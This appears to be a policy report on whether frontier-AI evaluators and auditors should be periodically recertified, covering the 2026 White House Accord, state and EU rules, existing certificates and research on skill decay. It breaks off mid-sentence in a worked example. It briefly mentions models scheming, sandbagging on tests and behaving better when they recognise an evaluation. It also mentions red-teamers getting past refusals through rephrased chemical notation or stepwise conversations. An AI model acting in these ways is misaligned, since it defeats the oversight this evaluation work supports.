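# Should evaluators and auditors of frontier AI face periodic competence recertification?

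## Who checks frontier AI systems, and what would recertifying them mean?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model that can write software and explain laboratory methods to a student can also help someone break into a network or work on a biological weapon, so developers test their models before release, and outsiders sometimes test them too. Periodic competence recertification would give these testers a certificate that they could keep only by showing, every year or every few years, that they can still do the job. Doctors and airline pilots already face similar rules. Demand for AI testers is growing. Under the voluntary White House Accord, six companies have promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says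 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

To set a cut-off for "most capable", *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier while its performance on a broad set of general benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. This cut-off moves as the best systems improve, so a model that someone learned to test thoroughly last year may no longer be frontier, and a rather different one may have taken its place.

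### Three kinds of checking

An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. To test whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, for example, evaluators ask biologists which steps defeat most people who try, turn those steps into questions about laboratory protocols, and score the model's answers. The scores can be hard to interpret. A test of pathogen knowledge may measure the ability to build a weapon, or only a good grasp of microbiology. A hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles but be a poor measure of the ability to carry out real attacks. Both examples come from *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Other evaluators study what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The research organisation Apollo Research, for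 instance, tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its users did not give it.

A red-teamer probes a system for failures as an adversary would. For example, if a model refuses to give instructions for making a toxic compound, the red-teamer might try again over a long conversation in which each question looks harmless, or write the compound in an unusual chemical notation that the safeguard does not recognise. Red-teaming is a branch of evaluation, but practitioners distinguish it from measuring what a model can do. OpenAI separates red-teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, from sessions in which subject experts try out a model and report on its abilities through surveys. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, similarly distinguishes between adversarial probing, tests of AI agents and capability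 assessment by experts.

An auditor checks a developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Much of the evidence comes from internal risk assessments, incident reports, decision logs and interviews with staff. METR, a non-profit that specialises in testing AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and say that frontier auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. An auditor reading such a report looks for bad reasoning as well as bad data. For example, the developer may have treated a failure to find danger as proof that there is none, or cited only the tests that went well.

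Checkers also differ in whether they produce new facts or weigh facts that others produced. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, classifies dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming of safeguards as producing facts. Auditors mostly weigh existing facts, though an auditor who doubts a developer's numbers may rerun the tests. METR does both kinds of work, so a person's job title is a poor guide to the skills that person needs.

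### Who does the work, and what they need to know

Developers' own staff make the first assessment of a new model's risks, and they know the system better than anyone outside. Few outside organizations do this work. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed a few specialist evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and a few government bodies, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK and US bodies have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. Assurance firms, which have long checked companies' security and privacy controls, have also begun to sell AI work.

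Most writers call any outside reviewer a "third party", whether or not the company under review hired them. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reserves the term for reviewers with no contract with that company and calls hired outsiders second parties. Testers employed by the developer are first parties, and the question of recertification covers them too.

Evaluators, red-teamers and auditors need different skills. Evaluators need enough machine learning to draw out a model's full ability, because one who prompts it badly will underestimate what it can do. They also need statistics, since a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. They need expertise in the danger they are testing for, such as a biologist's knowledge of pathogens or an experienced attacker's knowledge of cybersecurity. Red-teamers also need to know existing attacks and be inventive enough to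 find new ones. Auditors need to be able to trace a conclusion back to its evidence, notice what the company has left out, and record their steps so that someone else could repeat them.

The 15 professionals and experts interviewed by Groves and colleagues broadly agreed that people in AI assurance should show technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and how to apply it in practice. Avani Desai, who runs the assurance firm Schellman, divides the field into technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attacks, and assurance professionals, who understand controls and evidence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Schellman sells this kind of assurance, so Desai has a stake in how the field is divided, but the point seems right.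 Brundage and colleagues reach much the same view and expect a lead auditor to hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. Any certificate would therefore have to specify a competence narrower than "AI evaluation".

### Certificates, accreditation and licences

Certification is a statement by a recognised body that a person has shown a defined competence. A professional body usually grants it after training and an exam. Accreditation is a statement by an authority that an organisation is competent to audit, test or certify. In Britain that authority is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, describes one option for the AI market in which the Service would assess assurance firms for competence, impartiality and consistency. An authority may also accredit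 the body that certifies individuals. Not everyone keeps to this distinction. Brundage and colleagues, for example, use "accreditation program" for a proposal that would credential people as well as firms.

A licence is legal permission required to do a kind of work. Only a government, or a body it has authorised, can grant one. An American surgeon needs a licence from a state medical board to operate, while a specialty certificate is a separate document issued by a different institution.

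Recertification is the conditional renewal of a time-limited certificate, normally by the body that issued it. The consequences of failing depend on whether evaluators need the certificate to work. If it is voluntary and clients ignore it, a person who fails loses a credential but can keep testing models. If a statute or a major client requires it, the certificate functions much like a licence, and a person who fails can no longer do that work.

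### What a renewal can demand

The least demanding condition for recertification is a set number of training hours. Counting hours lets a certifying body spot people who have drifted out of the field, and it gives employers a reason to release staff for courses. But the body can't tell from the hours whether someone learned anything. An evaluator could fill the quota with lectures on methods that worked for an earlier generation of models.

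A knowledge exam checks more. Some models deliberately underperform on tests, which specialists call sandbagging. An exam can reveal that a candidate has never heard of sandbagging, but not whether a candidate who can define it would recognise it in several thousand lines of test logs. Exams also tend to use questions with settled answers, which in a young field may not be the most important questions.

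In a practical test, or proficiency test, the candidate works on real or realistic cases for which the examiner knows the right answers. The most demanding version is the planted-fault test, in which the examiner hides known defects and counts how many the candidate finds. For an auditor, the defect might be a conclusion in a safety report that goes further than its evidence supports. For an evaluator, it might be a scoring script that marks some correct answers wrong, making the model look weaker than it is. Including cases without defects also identifies candidates who flag everything. But examiners can plant only the kinds of fault they already know about, and results from a few cases depend a good deal on luck. Candidates who know they are being tested may also take more care than they would in the last week before a product launch.

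Review of recent work avoids that last problem, because the reviewer reads what the person did for a client. The reviewer can spot poor records and unsupported conclusions but will mostly not spot missed dangers, since nobody has a complete list of the dangers a real model poses. To find them, the reviewer would have to repeat part of the evaluation with the same access, but Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessments mostly run under individually negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality. When several specialists contributed to one audit, the reviewer must also work out whose competence the work reflects. This kind of review resembles inspection, in which an outside body examines finished audits, except that the reviewer is judging a person.

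None of these conditions tests honesty. An auditor could log the hours, pass the exam and find every planted fault, and still leave a known flaw out of a report to keep the client happy.

### The claim and the reply

The case for recertification starts with how fast AI changes. Under the one-year cut-off, someone who qualified two years ago trained on models that are no longer at the frontier, unless the field has stood still. Brundage and colleagues warn that traditional standards change over years while AI capabilities change within months. A lifetime certificate stays valid even if little of the holder's knowledge still applies.

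If an evaluator misses a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model to millions of people, and everyone who relied on the all-clear will be wrong at the same time. The client would struggle to notice the mistake, because a report that found nothing dangerous reads the same whether the model is safe or the tester was weak. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the outcome of adversarial testing depends heavily on the tester's skill and creativity. Buyers who cannot tell good work from bad have little reason to pay for good work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from rivals who undercut them by doing the job badly. A regular test with a known pass mark would give buyers some evidence of an evaluator's competence.

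One objection is that nobody may yet know how to set the test. Building AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend remains notoriously difficult, according to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group. If specialists cannot agree on what a sound evaluation of a model looks like, examiners will struggle to mark a candidate's attempt at one. They would test textbook knowledge instead, and candidates would study for that. This is Goodhart's law: once people must hit a measure, they work on the measure and neglect what it stood for. Red-teamers would suffer most, since much of their value lies in attacks that nobody has written down. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted certification but doubted that it would make practice consistent enough to improve the work.

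Opponents add that the field has too few evaluators to lose any. The Frontier Model Forum observes that few organisations can do rigorous outside assessments, and that few people combine skill at testing models with deep knowledge of a particular danger. The British government, in DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, reports that outside providers face skills shortages and have trouble keeping pace with AI's capabilities. A virologist who tests models for three weeks a year and spends the rest in a laboratory might stop testing if recertification required a fee and a month of revision, and then nobody competent may be left to assess that class of danger. Removing a weak evaluator might matter less, since that person may have been one of several on a team. Exams would also lag behind the field. A committee needs time to write questions, try them out and agree on the answers,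 so the exam would be slowest to cover the newest knowledge, which is the best reason for retesting anyone.

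## What must an AI auditor prove today?

As of early December 2026, a person can audit a frontier AI company without having passed an exam on AI. Several American rules mention outside auditors, but most have yet to take effect, and they require expertise only in general terms. Professional bodies and training companies sell certificates in AI auditing and governance, but the exams mostly cover how an organisation manages AI and include little on how to find out what a model can do.

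### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the document has two pages, including one for signatures. It commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outsider checks again, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

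Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the Accord's commitment that each company "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work as intended. A company can therefore hire either. Desai complains that the Accord does not define who qualifies for the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. As a result, two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

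The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those might later include qualifications for auditors, but the companies being audited would then decide who is qualified to audit them.

The deadlines were set on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to hire its auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Hiring them a month before the minimum standards are due is awkward, because an auditor needs criteria to audit against. An auditor who arrives in January may end up helping to write the controls, and Desai cites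 that kind of help as a reason to doubt a firm's objectivity when it later reviews them.

The December statement also describes a different job from the September text, which calls for a check on controls. In the Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", which is closer to an evaluator's work. The difference is probably due to loose drafting, but a company that followed the December wording would look for different skills.

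Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN shares Desai's complaint, and the headline of his Federal News Network piece calls for rules for auditors under the Accord. Both firms sell assurance, and formal entry requirements would probably favour firms that already have accreditation and trained staff. Critics who don't sell assurance also see gaps. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His objection is about what auditors get to examine, so it only partly supports the two vendors.

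Eleven days before the signing, evaluators had set out their own conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories that calls on frontier companies to embed outside evaluators. Under its terms, no frontier company could own or govern an evaluating organisation, do other significant business with it or make its pay depend on its findings. On competence, the letter calls for several organisations across the main areas of risk, each with "deep relevant technical expertise" and free to say where their conclusions differ. This offers another way to guard against a weak evaluator. If two teams test a model for the same danger and only one finds it, their disagreement exposes the miss without any exam. But this requires enough competent teams to test for the same dangers, and the field is short of them.

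Desai also mentions a product in which technical testers already retest AI agents every quarter. AIUC and the American accountants' institute AICPA have paired AIUC's certification scheme for agents with SOC 2, an examination in which an accountant reports on a company's security controls. The quarterly tests assess the agents, though, and Desai adds that better methods cannot guarantee credible results unless the assessors using them also show expertise.

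### Illinois asks for "demonstrated competence"

Illinois has gone further than any other state by requiring frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law in July 2026 as part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent duty in the AI laws of California or New York. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay gives developers time to build compliance programmes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

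The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the governor's signature, requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". That competence includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

This requirement applies to the firm and is fairly loose. A firm with a record of hiring good specialists could meet it even if the people it sends to a particular audit are new to the work. The clause also does not specify who must be satisfied that the firm is competent. The developer chooses the auditor, so presumably the developer judges first and the attorney general can object afterwards. The clause requires no exam or certificate and sets no expiry date for a firm's qualification. A developer must engage an auditor every year,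 so competence could be reconsidered each time, but a firm that qualified in 2028 might offer the same evidence in 2031.

The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a written body of standards that requires the auditor to be competent. Frontier AI has no equivalent. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a survey of the new state laws by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the risk management framework that the US standards institute NIST released in 2023 as the only generally recognised one for AI. That framework is voluntary and is mainly a guide for organisations that build or use AI, so it would not help much in deciding whether an auditor is competent.

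The audit covers compliance. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially done these things and assesses its internal controls. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and each model's report must state how far outside evaluators were involved. The Illinois General Assembly text requires the auditor to be competent but sets no competence requirement for these evaluators, who may test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

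An auditor could still criticise weak testing. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, though it may restrict note-taking and require the review to take place on its premises. That access might let an auditor with the right background see that the tests behind a safety claim were poor, but others would see only that tests had been run and written up.

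Two smaller provisions would matter to any future scheme for certifying individual auditors. The audit report must list the people who took part, and the lead auditor must sign it. If a legislature later wanted to require personal certificates, it would already have a named person to attach them to. Financial audits in many countries similarly name the responsible partner. The developer must also publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, so outsiders may be able to see who did the work.

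### California and Virginia

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organisations", which are AI auditors that the state recognises as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks (final text reproduced in the legislation tracker GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The system is a form of accreditation, although the definition of an AI auditor can include a single person.

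An applicant must submit qualifications that demonstrate its competence, together with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, manages conflicts of interest, stays independent of the companies it assesses and engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise". The law does not define "sufficient", so the agency must do so with help from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

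Reviewing an applicant's proposed methods is a better check than reading a list of degrees. An examiner could spot an applicant who plans to rely on a benchmark that every current model already passes. But the examiner would not see the applicant run a test, and good evaluators differ from poor ones partly in what they do when a test gives a strange result.

The designation has no fixed term. Each organisation must file an annual report that summarises its standards and methods and lists changes to its governance, funding and application details. The agency can suspend or end a designation, and must consider, among other things, conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's competence. The agency must also revise its criteria regularly to keep up with technology. The law does not require designated organisations to qualify again when the criteria change, so the standard for new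 applicants could rise each year while earlier entrants keep their designation under the old one.

As first introduced, the bill would have had the attorney general designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to oversee and certify AI models, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). Those bodies would have had more power than the ones in the final law, which may explain why the drafters wanted their designations to expire. The agency might still put an end date on designations under the final law when it writes its procedures.

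SB 813 gives developers a reason to consider hiring one of these organisations, though it does not require them to. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A court may then hear argument about the auditor's skill, and both sides would probably ask when the auditor last proved it.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition, which testified at hearings on both measures, it prohibits anyone outside the register from offering or conducting an AI audit, so registration works as a licence. CIO Dive describes the register's standards as covering independence, transparency and integrity. That list does not include competence, so California does not seem to require auditors to prove their skill.

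Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing independent AI auditors through a new or existing agency. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to be considering a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended. That bill would be a natural place to decide whether licences expire and what holders must do to renew them.

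### Europe and Congress

The European Union has the most specific rules on who should test frontier models, in the code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones.

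Under that chapter, developers should staff their evaluation teams with people who combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question. Its examples of suitable backgrounds are a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience; having designed a published or widely used evaluation method; and three years of applied work in a relevant field. Developers must normally also bring in independent external evaluators, who need expertise in the area of risk, experience of evaluating models and proper information security.

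Unlike the Illinois clause, this list covers the people who test the model, including the developer's own staff. But every item on it is a past accomplishment that never expires. Someone who designed a method widely used in 2024 would still qualify in 2030. The developer also decides who meets the description, at least until a regulator asks.

The code makes an exception for developers who have looked for qualified external evaluators and failed to find any. If Europe required evaluators to recertify periodically, some would let their certification lapse, and developers could more easily claim that nobody suitable was available. The stricter standard could then mean that fewer models get an outside evaluation, unless regulators tightened the exception at the same time.

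CDT includes federal bills, executive actions and industry plans among the US proposals for outside AI assessment in 2026. An early bill, the VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, came close to proposing a credential. It would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for AI assurance and an advisory committee recommend criteria for certifying the people and organisations that carry it out. The committee would have had to define competence before anyone could decide how often to check it.

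### The certificates on sale

Auditors can already buy credentials. Many concern ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records that an organisation uses to control its work with AI. An auditor might ask whether a company has a procedure for assessing a new AI system's effects, who is responsible for it, and whether the records show that staff followed it.

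Frontier developers undergo these audits. Schellman, Desai's company, issued Anthropic an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Such a certificate shows that a developer has an orderly process for deciding what to test and acting on the results, but not that a particular model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

Several companies certify individuals as lead auditors for this standard. PECB, a Canadian certification company, offers a typical program with a five-day course and a three-hour open-book exam. Passing the exam alone earns a provisional title. The full lead auditor title also requires five years of professional experience, including two in AI management, and 300 hours of audit work. The certificate lasts three years, and the holder renews it by logging professional development and paying annual fees.

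ISACA, an association for IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification, such as ISACA's own certificate for information systems auditors or an American accountancy licence. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions on AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools, and lasts two and a half hours. In 2025 it cost $459 for members and $599 for others. To keep the certificate, holders must pay a yearly fee, log ten hours of AI training a year and keep their underlying qualification current.

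The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has offered its AI Governance Professional certificate since 2024. Anyone can take the exam, which has 100 multiple-choice questions on AI law, risk frameworks and the governance of AI development and use. At 2025 prices, it costs $649 for members and $799 for non-members. The certificate lasts two years, and renewing it requires 20 continuing education credits, plus a maintenance fee for non-members.

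All of these certificates are renewable, so a form of recertification already exists in AI auditing. But none of the three bodies makes holders retake the exam. They count hours, which is the weakest of the possible conditions, so someone who passed in 2025 could renew for years without showing an examiner anything new. PECB's audit experience requirement and ISACA's entry condition filter out complete beginners, but a candidate can earn any of these certificates without ever testing a model. An auditor who knows the vocabulary of AI risk will ask a developer better questions, but may not know whether a low score on a hacking test reflects a weak model or a badly designed test.

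### Checks on the certifiers' own staff

The strongest requirement for repeated checks applies to organisations. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

Under the general standard, a certification body must define the competence it needs for each role, evaluate people before relying on them and keep monitoring them afterwards. For auditors, monitoring must combine observation during real audits, review of their reports, and feedback from clients or the market. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that the body's staff must understand AI technologies, how organisations develop and use them, and how to assess their risks and impacts. A national accreditation authority can then assess the body, and must reassess it at least every five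 years for the accreditation to continue.

Here an experienced observer watches the auditor work more than once. The observer can notice when an auditor accepts vague answers or fails to follow up a gap in the records, which an exam would be unlikely to reveal. But the observer usually works for the same firm as the auditor, and that firm wants to keep both its staff and its client. Observers also do not know what the auditor should have found, because nobody has planted faults in the client's records. Neither standard prescribes a common exam, so two accredited firms may require quite different levels of competence.

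### How much of this concerns testing frontier models?

Very little of what auditors must prove today concerns their ability to test frontier models. The three certificates and both ISO standards concern management, and they apply to a bank with a chatbot as much as to a frontier developer. The Illinois audit covers frontier companies, but it mainly checks whether they follow their own frameworks. California's criteria come somewhat closer, because applicants must explain how they would assess an AI system's risks. Only the EU code describes the competence of people who test frontier models, including developers' own evaluation staff.

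| Rule or credential | Who is covered | What they must show | What they must renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Outside auditor or evaluator of six companies | Independence, without a definition | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Firms that audit large frontier developers, from 2028 | "Demonstrated competence"; no exam | Nothing, though audits are annual |
| California SB 813 | AI auditors that seek state designation | Qualifications, methods and expert staff, under criteria due by 2028 | Annual report; no fixed term |
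| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers AI audits in the state | Independence, transparency and integrity | Unclear |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet; a study of licensing | Undecided | Undecided |
| EU code of practice | Developers' evaluation teams and external evaluators | Research record, evaluation work or relevant experience | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42006 with 17021-1 | Bodies that certify AI management systems, and their staff | Competence against criteria that the body defines | Continuing monitoring of auditors; reassessment of accredited bodies |
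| PECB lead auditor | Individuals | Written exam, plus experience for the full title | Training hours and fees, over three years |
| ISACA AI audit certificate | Individuals with an audit qualification | Multiple-choice exam | Ten training hours and a fee each year |
| IAPP governance certificate | Any individual | Multiple-choice exam | 20 credits every two years, with a fee or membership |

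## How fast does an evaluator's competence go out of date?

The qualifications listed in the EU code never expire, but evaluators can lose the competence behind them through forgetting or obsolescence. People forget skills they don't use, so after a year without running a test, they work more slowly and make more mistakes. Practice, even on old material, restores those skills. Knowledge becomes obsolete when the field changes and some of what an evaluator remembers is no longer true or useful. The evaluator then needs to learn new material. People with outdated knowledge would still pass a renewal exam that reused its old questions, because it would only detect forgetting.

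### Forgetting through disuse

Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, pooled 1,352 results from 457 sources on what happens to a physical skill when people stop using it. Each result compares performance at the end of training with performance after a break, in standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation takes someone from the middle of the trained group to about the 16th percentile. These are the losses that Tatel's models predict:

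| Months without regular use | Loss in accuracy | Loss in speed | Loss on mixed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| 24 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 2.07 |

The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), also expresses the loss as a share of what people gained in training. People had lost half of their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months, half of their gain on mixed measures after 11 months, and half of their gain in speed after 13 months.

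People lost accuracy more slowly on real tasks, such as medical procedures and sports, than on artificial laboratory ones. Complex tasks seemed to hold up better than simple ones, though several of those differences were not statistically significant. Occasional practice during the break slowed the loss of accuracy by about 0.06 standard deviations a month, a large effect compared with the average loss of 0.08. Practice made no clear difference to speed.

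The predictions for longer breaks are uncertain, because only 29 of the 493 breaks that Tatel analysed lasted more than six months, and only 14 lasted more than a year. The bottom row of the table therefore mostly extends a straight line. The length of the break also explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) lists flaws in how researchers design, measure and interpret such studies, and concludes that there is still no definitive answer to how much skill people keep.

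A bigger problem here is that every skill in the analysis involved bodily movement. Tatel left out multiple-choice tests and spoken recall, and reading test logs is closer to those tasks than to inserting a breathing tube. Older reviews that Tatel summarises found that people retain practised skills better than factual knowledge, so an evaluator's command of facts might fade faster than the table suggests. An earlier meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998) included mental tasks and, by Tatel's account, found a loss of more than one standard deviation after a year, but that estimate came from only three data points. It seems safe to say that a year away reduces an evaluator's competence, but this evidence is not enough to estimate by how much.

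Tatel concludes from early studies that people relearn an old skill in less time than they first needed to learn it. In one of these studies, from 1906, a psychologist named Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. If evaluators are similar, forgetting is fairly easy to fix.

### Knowledge that stops being true

Practising doctors use their skills every week, so disuse is unlikely to be the main reason for any decline in those skills. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with age or years in practice. In 32 of them, more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome. In another 13, they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Thirteen evaluations found no association, two found that performance rose and then fell,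 and only two found that more experienced doctors did better on some or all outcomes and worse on none. The results were most consistent for knowledge. In all 12 studies that measured it, doctors who were younger or had qualified more recently did better.

One of those 12 studies shows obsolescence especially clearly. It surveyed 1,211 doctors about treatments for heart attacks. Those under 40 were more likely than older doctors to believe in drugs that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in treatments that research had discredited, such as giving lidocaine as a precaution. Doctors who still believed in lidocaine had outdated knowledge, but they hadn't forgotten anything. Choudhry and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that doctors learn their methods in training and don't update them regularly.

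The review has serious limits, most of which it acknowledges. Its studies generally compared older and younger doctors instead of following the same doctors over time. The younger ones had trained when evidence-based medicine was already common, so the gap may reflect a generational difference that will shrink. Researchers who found no effect of age may not have reported it. Several of the knowledge studies relied on volunteers. The review also treats age and years in practice as interchangeable, so ageing itself could account for part of the result.

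Later research reached different conclusions. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers 63 evaluations published between June 2004 and November 2020. Experience was associated with better care, at least in part, in 27 of them and with worse care in 14, while 22 found no association. The advantage was clearest for safety in surgery. In *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (2026), Heybati, Jacox and colleagues likewise found that patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, though the differences were inconsistent and often insignificant. In the three studies of non-surgical care, there was some sign that patients of younger doctors did better. All 17 studies in that review were observational, and the reviewers rated each as having at least a moderate risk of bias.

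Surgeons may gain more from repetition, while doctors who mainly prescribe drugs depend more on knowledge that changes. That would fit both sets of findings, but it is a guess. The newer reviews covered care and its results, so they do not overturn the finding that older doctors knew less about recent advances, but they make it doubtful that this gap usually leads to worse care.

### How quickly AI evaluation changes

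Medicine changes over decades, and many of the studies in Choudhry's review compared doctors who had qualified ten or twenty years apart. In AI, some facts go out of date within months. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and 2D animation, and measures how often human reviewers judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best score rose from 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025 to 16.1% by 1 July 2026, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026). Claude Fable 5, which achieved that score, already has a successor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

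An evaluator who qualified in October 2025 would have learned that agents fail at almost all paid projects. If they still believed that eight months later, they might skip a test of unsupervised work as pointless. But their understanding of the index itself, including why reviewers compare the work with a professional's, would still be useful, as would the habit of asking whether a high score carries over to other work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and that none met its standard for employees.

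Benchmarks also go out of date. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish the models reliably. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. An evaluator who relies on a saturated benchmark may conclude from two nearly equal scores that a new model is no more capable than the last, when the test could not measure the difference. Keeping the questions secret did not appear to reduce saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

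Saturation was only weakly related to a benchmark's age. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Some benchmarks evidently saturate almost immediately, while others last for years. However, Akhtar and colleagues included only benchmarks with reasonably current scores, so they probably missed old ones that everyone had abandoned.

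Test results may also become less trustworthy as models change. If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would with real users. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

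A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Deciding whether to withhold a conclusion for that reason is a fairly new part of an evaluator's job. Models' ability to recognise evaluations was first measured systematically in 2025, so evaluators who trained earlier had to learn to make this decision at work.

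Researchers have already had to revise their method for measuring this ability. In 2025 Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them to test every model. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set understates the ability of some newer models, by up to 0.08 on the same scale, and now select questions for each model separately. They also found that the scores depend partly on which model wrote the real-use transcripts, and added a correction for this.

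Much of the older method stayed the same, though. Li and colleagues kept four of the five original questions and dropped one that wrongly assumed every real conversation has a human user. An automated system that sorts email, for example, may have none. They also still showed a model a transcript and asked where it came from. Someone who learned the 2025 version would more likely need an afternoon with the new paper than a new qualification.

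### A worked example

No one has measured how fast an evaluator's knowledge becomes obsolete, but a simple calculation shows what different rates would mean. Assume that half of a syllabus is obsolete after *h* years, half of the remainder after another *h* years, and so on. Assume too that evaluators learn everything on the syllabus for each exam and nothing new until the next one. The share still valid *t* years after the exam is then

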